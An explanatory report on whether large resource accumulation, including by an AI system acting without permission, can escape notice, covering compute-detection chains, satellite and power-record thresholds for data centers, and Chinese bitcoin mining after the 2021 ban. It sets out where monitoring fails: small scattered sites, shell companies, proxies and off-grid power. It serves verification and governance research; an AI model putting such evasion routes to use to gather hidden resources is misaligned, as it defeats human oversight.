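# Whether any actor can accumulate resources on a large scale without being noticed

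## Why large-scale growth is expected to be noticed

Large-scale accumulation means gathering enough computing power, money or material to do something others would want to know about beforehand. The actor may be a company, a state, a criminal network or, in recent discussions, an artificial intelligence (AI) system acting without permission from the people who run it. A common argument holds that no such actor can grow very large in secret, because growth uses electricity, requires purchases and moves money, all of which leave evidence.

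A government that accepts the argument that large-scale growth will be noticed can leave small users alone and concentrate on the few large ones. Otherwise, it has to plan for actors who reach a dangerous size before anyone notices them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power, or "compute", is detectable because it comes from physical machines, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. The largest AI computers at the time contained tens of thousands of AI chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts (as much as tens of thousands of American homes) and filled buildings the size of several football fields. Such a building cost up to several billion dollars, and its owner had to go through a complex process to get permits and power. The paper adds that a handful of firms dominate the supply of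 advanced chips, which makes the chips easier to track.

They also listed exceptions. An owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had yet demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer. Developers might learn to spread one training run, the long computation that produces a model, over many sites. An outsider who finds a data center still does not know what its machines are computing.

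### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Growth that matters requires large physical or financial resources.
2. Gathering them leaves traces, meaning observable effects such as a power load, a purchase record, a bill or a bank transfer.
3. Someone records the traces.
4. The traces stand out from the background, which is the innocent activity of the same kind among which an observer has to pick them out.
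5. An observer can connect them to the right actor.
6. Somebody can act in time.

Short statements of the argument tend to give the first two and let the other four ride along.

The first premise is easiest to test with numbers, which for AI requires a common unit of computing power. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

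*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for large-scale AI work at thousands of chips running for several months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, which implies that each run would need the equivalent of tens of thousands of H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices 16 H100 chips at about $500,000. At that rate, 10,000 of them cost a little over $300 million, excluding the building.

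So the first premise looks sound for the most advanced AI, at least for now, but that may change. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Better chips also fit the same compute into a smaller building. H100e measures what an actor can do, while the traces depend on how many chips it buys and how much power they draw, so an actor with newer chips can have the same capability and leave a smaller trace. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous without using much compute.

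### Five steps from a trace to a response

The other premises form a chain of five steps, which an office theft can illustrate. Suppose a clerk takes printer paper home every evening, planning to sell it once he has a vanload. The theft leaves a trace because the cupboard empties faster than it should. The office manager records that trace if she counts the stock each month. She recognises the count as unusual only if she knows roughly how much the office prints. She then has to attribute the loss to the clerk, though she could plausibly blame a colleague with a long report to print. Finally, she has to act before he sells the paper.

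Leaving traces involves only the first step, or at most the first two. The clerk's thefts, for example, are fully recorded in the stock book even if nobody ever opens it. Being noticed also requires recognition and attribution, and being stopped requires all five steps. An accumulation counts as conspicuous here only if it is likely to pass all five before it reaches the size that matters.

People who study real monitoring find that it detects growth well after the first step. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to check whether a country is keeping to limits on AI. Governments could, for example, watch power consumption for loads that suggest a large cluster (a group of chips working as one system), search customs data for surges in chip imports, or have banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They also describe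 a way to evade each of these methods, and caution that rough power measurements may catch only large violations.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners about detecting AI systems that escape control, suggests that large construction projects are easier to recognise than unusual activity inside a computer, though the evidence is the individual opinions of two interviewees. A specialist in satellite imagery was hopeful about detecting construction, because analysts can follow the building of very large data centers through satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. A security engineer described years of attempts to flag odd server or browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that".

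Large sums of money are not automatically noticed either. Wasil and colleagues mention three whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day in customer funds. The bank's own books presumably held traces of this all along, but exposing it took people who understood the entries and were willing to report them.

Attribution often fails because of shell companies, which are registered companies that have little or no business of their own and hold assets or make payments on someone else's behalf. A bank can record a payment and flag it as unusual but still attribute it to the wrong party.

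For the last step, Wasil and colleagues ask that warnings be "early and reliable". Reliable means that a violation would very probably be detected, and early means that this would happen before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. The detection lag, which is the time between the start of an accumulation and its recognition by an outsider able to act, is therefore important. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, an observer who is a year late would find about four times the capacity that a timely one would have found. OpenAI grew in the open, though, and a hidden actor would probably grow more slowly.

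Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps in the chain succeeds independently with probability 0.8. All five then succeed with a probability of only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. But a large accumulation leaves several kinds of trace, and each gives observers another chance to notice it. With three independent chains of this sort, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 0.70. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods for much this reason. However, the chains may not be independent. A single shell company can put the wrong name on the customs form, the bank transfer and the power contract, which breaks all three chains at the same step.

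### What "inherently" adds

In its strongest form, the argument is that size alone exposes a large accumulation of resources, no matter who is watching or what the actor does to hide it. The reasons Sastry and colleagues give for detectability only partly support this claim.

Power demand, waste heat and floor space follow from a cluster's size, so ten thousand chips give off about the same heat in any country. Permits, however, exist because a law requires them, and chips are easy to trace largely because the industry currently has few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If a dozen more companies entered each of these markets, a cluster of a given size would give off just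 as much heat, but its owner's purchases would be harder to trace.

What the public can learn about data centers also depends on rules and on search effort. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that state and local laws in the United States vary, so the public cannot see all construction information. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map of AI data centers covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the map covered 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. Coverage increased because Epoch AI widened its search, and some enormous new sites probably contributed.

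Taken literally, "inherently" fits only the first of the five steps. Size can produce a trace, but recognizing it requires someone who is looking and knows what normal looks like. A weaker claim deserves more attention, which is that beyond some size the traces may become so big that almost any competent observer would come across them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding a facility of 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they do not rule it out.

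### Two meanings of "large"

"Large" can mean large enough to matter or large relative to the background. The argument that large-scale growth will be noticed needs both, because the actor has to become visible before it becomes dangerous. If a clerk steals a vanload of paper from a firm of five people, it will be missed, but at a head office of two thousand the loss will pass for ordinary printing, even though he has the same amount to sell.

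A cluster of 10,000 H100e meets Baker and colleagues' threshold for large-scale AI work and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is a tiny fraction of the world's total stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million "chips", but the number matches Epoch AI's totals in H100e.

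| Yardstick | Size in H100e | 10,000 H100e as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site known to Epoch AI, August 2024 | 80,000 | 12.5% |
| Largest single site known to Epoch AI, June 2025 | 300,000 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI's total capacity, 2025 | 1.7 million | 0.6% |
| World stock, on the estimates above | about 20 million | 0.05% |

The share in the last line is one part in 2,000, and it keeps falling. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them, enough for 200 such clusters.

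A cluster's share of the world stock can mislead, however, about whether it will be noticed, because hardly any observer makes that comparison. An electricity company compares a new customer with the others on its own grid. A cluster of this size, which draws about 10 megawatts, might be the biggest request it gets that year, even though hundreds of data centers elsewhere draw as much. A chip maker compares an order with its other orders. A bank that sees a $300 million payment may not know that it is for chips. The same accumulation can stand out in some records and not in others, so whether it is noticed depends on who holds the revealing records and whether they have any reason to read them.

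### Who relies on the argument, and how far

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, relies on part of this argument. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. But the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored sites. That is less than a millionth of the world stock, and they do not expect a cluster so small to stand out. States would therefore have to find existing chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence services,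 inspections and whistleblowers, and track new chips from the moment of production.

Baker and colleagues take a similar approach to rules on large-scale AI. They treat the search for hidden data centers as separate from checking the declared ones. To find hidden sites, they rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies, with satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

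Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful. They think the search for hidden capacity is the part of any such agreement that fails first as the relevant size shrinks. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e as traceable to an owning company. They think outsiders could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it would be enough to fill a hundred clusters of 10,000. However, the figure measures gaps in public knowledge, since an owner unknown to Epoch AI may be known to the seller or the tax office. Some unknown part of those gaps may be concealment.

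One estimate is that outsiders can find most facilities larger than roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It assumes the owner is not trying to hide and, according to its source, rests on a single open-research analysis.

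## AI data centers at four sizes, seen by satellites and in power records

The estimate of 10,000 H100e depends mostly on cooling. A computer chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, which has to leave the building or the machines shut down. A site that draws 10 megawatts (MW) gives off about as much heat as 5,000 two-kilowatt room heaters running constantly. A site's capacity therefore determines how much power and cooling equipment it needs.

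Much of that equipment usually stands outdoors. An air-cooled chiller is a long metal box with fans that blow outside air over coils of hot refrigerant. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water under much larger fans.

Estimates of power per chip depend on what they include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the servers. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 1 kilowatt. Cooling and power supplies add to both figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes by default that a site's peak draw is 20% higher than that of its computers at the big cloud companies and 40% higher elsewhere. These differences are small compared with the factors of ten that follow.

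### One cluster at four sizes

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100–130 MW | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers | Large cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
| 10,000 H100e | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
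| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | Small units like ordinary air conditioning | Mid-sized businesses with refrigeration or telecom equipment |

At 100,000 H100e the site is a large industrial project. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, planned at 100 MW, has 20 halls and a footprint of 100,000 square metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Such a site typically also has rows of backup diesel generators and a substation that connects it to the grid. Some cryptocurrency mines use as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and single mines reach 500 MW.

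A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, about the floor area of a supermarket. Buildings of that size hardly ever have a cooling tower, because the towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A big cooling plant therefore stands out beside a building as small as the cluster's, though it would be unremarkable beside one nine times as large.

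At 1,000 H100e, data centers no longer have cooling towers. Manufacturers' 1 MW designs use air-cooled chillers, and one or two of these can carry the whole load. Hospitals, hotels and mid-sized offices have the same kind of chillers on their roofs. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so an analyst who flagged every one would mostly flag large, ordinary buildings.

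A cluster of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Outdoor units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings release its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no external feature distinguishes it.

This is why they put the limit for undisguised sites at about 10,000 H100e. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and they stress that the uncertainty about deliberate concealment is large.

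### The evidence for the 10,000 threshold

Part of this argument rests on engineering and doesn't depend on satellite images. The direct test comes from an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into data centers and other buildings, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

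Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites, which makes the score of 100% hard to interpret. If there were ten large sites, a classifier that misses one in five would still have about an 11% chance of finding them all (0.8¹⁰). With a hundred sites, that chance would be practically zero. None of the four misses lies between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range recognition starts to fail.

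Koopmanschap and Barten think a single study like this is enough to show that outsiders can detect sites of this size, but not to establish the smallest site that anyone could detect. More effort might lower the limit.

I would add false alarms to the list of doubts, except that the figures needed to judge them are missing.

A classifier's score for true sites doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings it flags by mistake, and the results of searching a whole country are usable only if that number is low. If the classifier wrongly flags one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings produces 1,000 false alarms. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, so the false alarms from one country could outnumber all the real sites of that size in the world.

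The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious, for related reasons. It considers satellite images good for monitoring known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones, because even very large data centers can look like generic industrial buildings. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present". This is compatible with Clymer's result, since recognising a data center in a picture is easier than choosing which pictures to examine.

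### How Epoch AI maps data centers

To map data centers, Epoch AI's researchers usually start from company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases, and then look for the sites in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they scanned images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

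Permits provide details that the satellite images don't show. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may list the number of generators, the planned buildings, the address and the owner.

To estimate a site's computing power, the researchers count its cooling units and fans and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these into cooling capacity. Then:

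IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the power the computers use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. If the researchers do not know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

The model's estimate can be checked against a permit for one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permitted flow implies about 212 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of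 IT power.

Some estimates are less accurate. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure, and further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4. However, the researchers tuned the model partly on those same reference figures, so the comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy.

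Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of its size, but they might have missed a smaller error.

For a warning system, size estimates that are off by a factor of 1.4 or even 2 are tolerable. An analyst who mistook a site of 100,000 H100e for one of 50,000 would still see that it was enormous. Identifying who uses a site is harder, because AI companies often rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under secret arrangements. Epoch AI may know a site's owner and size without knowing who uses it.

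### Sites not found and sites not searched for

Epoch AI's latest estimate, dated November 6, 2026, is that its map covers 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The central estimate puts the other 55% at unmapped sites.

Epoch AI has not searched for every data center, so that 55% does not measure how often a search fails to find one. It prioritizes the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

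Some sites would be hard to identify even in a determined search. Large data centers usually have visible cooling equipment, but Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon presumably did not choose this design to hide anything, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

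The map is also a weak test of the 10,000 threshold, because most of the capacity it covers is at sites far larger than 10 MW. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 MW. The map is good evidence that outsiders can find and measure very large sites, at least when their owners announce them, apply for permits and otherwise behave normally.

The Ajman site was hard to identify from satellite images until its developer, Khazna, announced the project on October 15, 2024. An image from May 3 shows fenced construction yards and storage units there. That image was available for five months before the announcement, but two construction yards next to a housing development could have become almost anything. Once analysts knew what was being built, the images became very useful. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, while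 an image from earlier that month showed foundations still unfinished.

### What power records add

An electricity company's customers come to it for power, so it does not need to search the landscape for data centers. A data center's load is also unusual because it stays high and nearly constant around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and cold stores also draw constant loads. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the utility will see a constant load of 10 MW but cannot tell from its size that the customer is running AI. At 1 MW, the customer resembles a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse. At 0.1 MW, it resembles a huge number of mid-sized businesses.

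Finer power measurements might separate AI from other work. During training, many chips compute together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe around a single chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The probe took 10 million readings a second, while a meter for the whole facility takes roughly 10. The equipment between that meter and the chips also smooths and dilutes the signal.

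Ten power readings a second are enough in principle to detect a one-second cycle, but ordinary billing data usually have only one reading every 15 minutes to an hour. Utilities' existing records can therefore reveal a large customer, but identifying AI training would require new equipment and the cooperation of whoever controls the connection. A government running a hidden site may also control the utility.

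An owner can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart consider secret generation on a large scale possible, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. But power plants also leave traces. Photographs from an inspection flight in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, although the available permits covered only 15. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. All five steps from trace to response succeeded in this case, but the site's location was already public.

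Heat may become easier to observe. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows activity at a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Such an image can show that a building is in operation, which an ordinary photograph often cannot. It does not show whether the machines inside are mining bitcoin or training AI, and SatVu already knew where the mine was.

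### Smaller needs and a larger background

Whether a threshold of 10,000 H100e is good enough depends on what a smaller site could do. Proposed agreements on AI often limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten collect several such limits: 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in one by Miotti and colleagues.

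Epoch AI counts an H100 as capable of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, which is an assumption, the time needed to reach each limit is easy to calculate:

| Size | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
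| 100 H100e | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

Under the highest limit, a violator in a hurry needs a site that would be hard to miss, but under the lowest it could finish in five months using a shipping container that looks like any other from outside. Whether large-scale growth gets noticed therefore depends on where the limit is set.

Better algorithms and better chips will both shrink the site a project needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. As an illustration, if the computing needed for some capability also halved each year, the power needed would fall 3.2-fold a year, and a project that takes 100 MW today would take about 10 MW in two years and 1 MW in four.

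The power needed for a given amount of computing may not fall that fast at real sites. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power for 1.019 million H100e, or about 0.8 kilowatts each. An H100 in its server uses 1.3 kilowatts, so the drop is roughly one year's improvement at the quoted rate, although the H100 was already in wide use in 2023. Power per H100e is still clearly falling, so a site below a fixed visibility limit in megawatts will be able to hold more and more computing power.

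As more lawful data centers are built around the world, analysts have more sites to examine when looking for a hidden one, though the hidden site's cooling towers remain just as visible. If lawful owners have to declare their sites, analysts can rule those out and focus on the rest. The growth in data centers therefore hinders detection most where nobody keeps a list of declared sites.

Whether the hidden project grows also matters. A reader's comment under *Plan A*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world stock were 20 million H100e, China could divert 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. The group's median for its future scenario is 1.5 million H100e, more than any single site on Epoch AI's map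 has today. A project that grows in proportion to the world stock can become physically very large while remaining a tiny share of it, unless its owner divides it among many sites. The group reports substantial uncertainty about these figures.

### What intelligence services might see

All of this evidence comes from open research, and governments can do more. Commercial satellite images start at around $15 per square kilometre. At that price, one pass over the entire United States (about 9.8 million square kilometres) would cost nearly $150 million, and images sharp enough to count fans could cost far more. Most research groups can't afford that, but a large state can, and it may have its own satellites anyway.

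Intelligence services can also combine images with intercepted communications, informants and confidential documents. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that these services may detect smaller sites than open research can, but say there is too little public information to estimate well how much smaller. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. But they expect that a site with strong security that is underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find through inspections and other searches.

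The reply is strongest for sites of about 10,000 H100e and above, which have distinctive features, so the main problem is the size of the area to search. It is weaker for small sites. Aircraft can photograph a building in much finer detail than satellites, but the extra detail doesn't help if the cooling equipment is ordinary air conditioning. Sensors that pick up vibrations or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the target, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country. Network surveillance is also limited, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

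For small sites, then, intelligence services would depend mainly on human sources and documents. Scher and Thiergart think that spies, whistleblowers, leaks and official interviews could be used within a year. But a small site employs fewer people and buys less equipment, so it has fewer potential informants and fewer records for them to pass on.

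## Bitcoin mining in China after the ban of 2021

China's underground bitcoin miners have kept a very large combined electrical load running across small sites for about five years. Mining machines rapidly guess numbers, and the owner of a machine that finds a number fitting the network's rule receives new bitcoin, so mining in effect turns electricity into money. The network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Anyone can therefore estimate the world's total guessing rate, or hashrate, from the current difficulty and the time between successes, but the total doesn't show where the machines are.

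China was the biggest Bitcoin mining country until Beijing banned all cryptocurrency trading and mining in 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's share of world mining, as shown on the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map, fell to practically zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.11%, second only to the United States.

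### How Cambridge places the miners

Most miners join a pool, a service that combines its members' computing power and shares out the rewards. Members connect to the pool from an internet address, which usually indicates their country. A few pools add up their members' hashrate by country and send only the totals to the Cambridge Centre. These pools account for about a third of the world's hashrate, and the Centre assumes that the rest is divided among countries in the same proportions.

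A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a proxy, an intermediate server that gives the pool its own address instead of the miner's. The map placed 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. One pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, so the researchers spread it over other provinces.

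Distant proxies can reduce a miner's income because they delay messages, and when two miners solve the puzzle at nearly the same moment, the one whose answer spreads more slowly may earn nothing. Miners who want to hide therefore normally choose a nearby proxy. Cambridge suspects that after the ban many miners in China kept running behind foreign addresses for a few months, then went back to Chinese proxies once they felt safer. If so, the estimate of zero mining in China was too low, and the September rise was less sudden than it appeared. Cambridge also doubts that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month.

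The world's total hash rate can be used to check whether machines stopped, because hiding a machine's location behind a proxy doesn't change it. On June 27, 2021, the total fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses per second. This was about 70% below the level it reached by late December, when the network had almost recovered to its size before the ban. Daily figures are noisy, but not enough to explain such a large fall, so a great many machines really did stop.

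The rebound looks less real. Cambridge's country figures imply that the world total rose from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. China's figure alone rose by 30 EH/s, so the other countries' figures must have fallen by about 14 EH/s in total, even though the figure for Kazakhstan, a favourite destination for miners leaving China, was still growing. It seems more likely that machines already running in China stopped appearing under foreign addresses than that miners elsewhere shut down.

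The 21% for January 2022 is therefore a rough estimate. It could be too low if some miners were still using foreign proxies, or too high if the sample, which is dominated by pools formerly based in China, overrepresented Chinese customers.

### What later estimates show

The Cambridge map stops in January 2022. Hashrate Index, a data service of the mining company Luxor, has since published its own estimates. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), these combine pool data with information on machine sales and on which miners adopt certain control software. Sales records can reveal machines whose owners hide their internet addresses, but Hashrate Index has data on only part of the market.

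Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share of global Bitcoin mining was 14%, a figure from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). The data company CryptoQuant put the share at 15% to 20%, according to TodayOnChain's *China Returns as Third Largest BTC Mining Hub With a 14% Share*. By the middle of 2026, the share was 12.2%, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

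| Period | China's share | Hashrate in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 EH/s | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

China's estimated hashrate has nearly tripled since January 2022, but its share of the global total has almost halved because the rest of the world grew faster. This comparison is approximate because the two estimates use different methods.

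Philpot attributes the recent decline partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, in China's far west. In December 2025 a post on X claimed that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. MEXC's *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?* calls this exaggerated because North American pools lost more hashrate than Chinese ones and most pools had recovered by December 18. But pools have foreign members, so a pool's nationality is weak evidence of where machines stopped. Hashrate Index's estimate for China fell from 145 to 120 EH/s between late 2025 and March 2026, while the world total barely changed, which suggests that at least some of the closures were real and lasting.

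### From a share to megawatts

Nobody can measure the network's electricity use directly. The Cambridge Centre models it by assuming that miners run only machines that make a profit. Its revised estimate for 2021 is 89 terawatt-hours, as Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* reports. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

89,000,000 megawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10,160 MW worldwide

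10,160 MW × 21.11% ≈ 2,100 MW in China

This estimate applies the January 2022 share to the average power draw of 2021 and assumes that Chinese machines were as efficient as those elsewhere. Even if it is off by a third, underground miners were using more power than the 824 MW used by the computers at OpenAI's Abilene site. The same electricity would power roughly 1.6 to 2.1 million H100 chips.

The load has probably stayed near that size. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) estimates that Bitcoin mining uses 138 terawatt-hours a year worldwide, and 12.2% of that is an average load of about 1,900 MW. Preliminary figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) would raise the estimate to around 2,600 MW, though they are based largely on a survey of mining companies.

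### Where the five steps broke down

Every mine draws power, and the power company that bills it has a record of the load. Some miners avoided leaving this record by using off-grid electricity, which no grid company meters. Cambridge names off-grid power and small, scattered sites as the main ways miners hid.

For mines on the grid, detecting the power use was easier than recognizing it as mining. A site that draws 1 MW looks much like a cold store in billing data, and 2,100 MW is enough for 2,100 such sites. LexisNexis reports that individual and corporate miners have also taken advantage of a data-center boom in some energy-rich provinces, where the power company would be unlikely to find another building full of computers unusual.

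Outsiders recognised the scale of mining in China long before anyone could have located the sites. CNBC reported on the country's underground mining in December 2021, six months after the ban, and Cambridge released its estimate of the national total the following May. Chinese officials may have found out much earlier.

An estimate of China's total mining does not show police where the mines are. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that public data have no regional breakdown for China. Its sources among machine sellers repeatedly named Xinjiang, but that region is about three times the size of France. Mining pools can locate their members more precisely from their internet addresses, unless the members use proxies, but the pools give Cambridge only country or province totals.

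Enforcement also depends on whether the people closest to a mine want it closed. A mine can buy electricity that a province could not otherwise sell, and it can bring rent to the owner of a half-empty data center. Local authorities therefore had reasons to tolerate mining that Beijing had banned, though these incentives do not establish how many officials knowingly did so.

Venezuela is a clearer case of mixed motives. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026 while its estimated hashrate rose by about 20% in a quarter. According to a specialist quoted by Philpot, the state runs most of the country's mines and directs its crackdown at private miners on the residential grid.

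### Malaysia, where the power company was the victim

Malaysia has no specific law on cryptocurrency mining, but tampering with an electricity meter is a crime. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises using power illegally to mine. It put its losses at 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.11 billion), according to The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025). That is about $80,000 per site. Khoo and Yunus's *RM5bil lost to power theft* reports a higher count from the deputy prime minister, 14,489 for 2020 to 2025.

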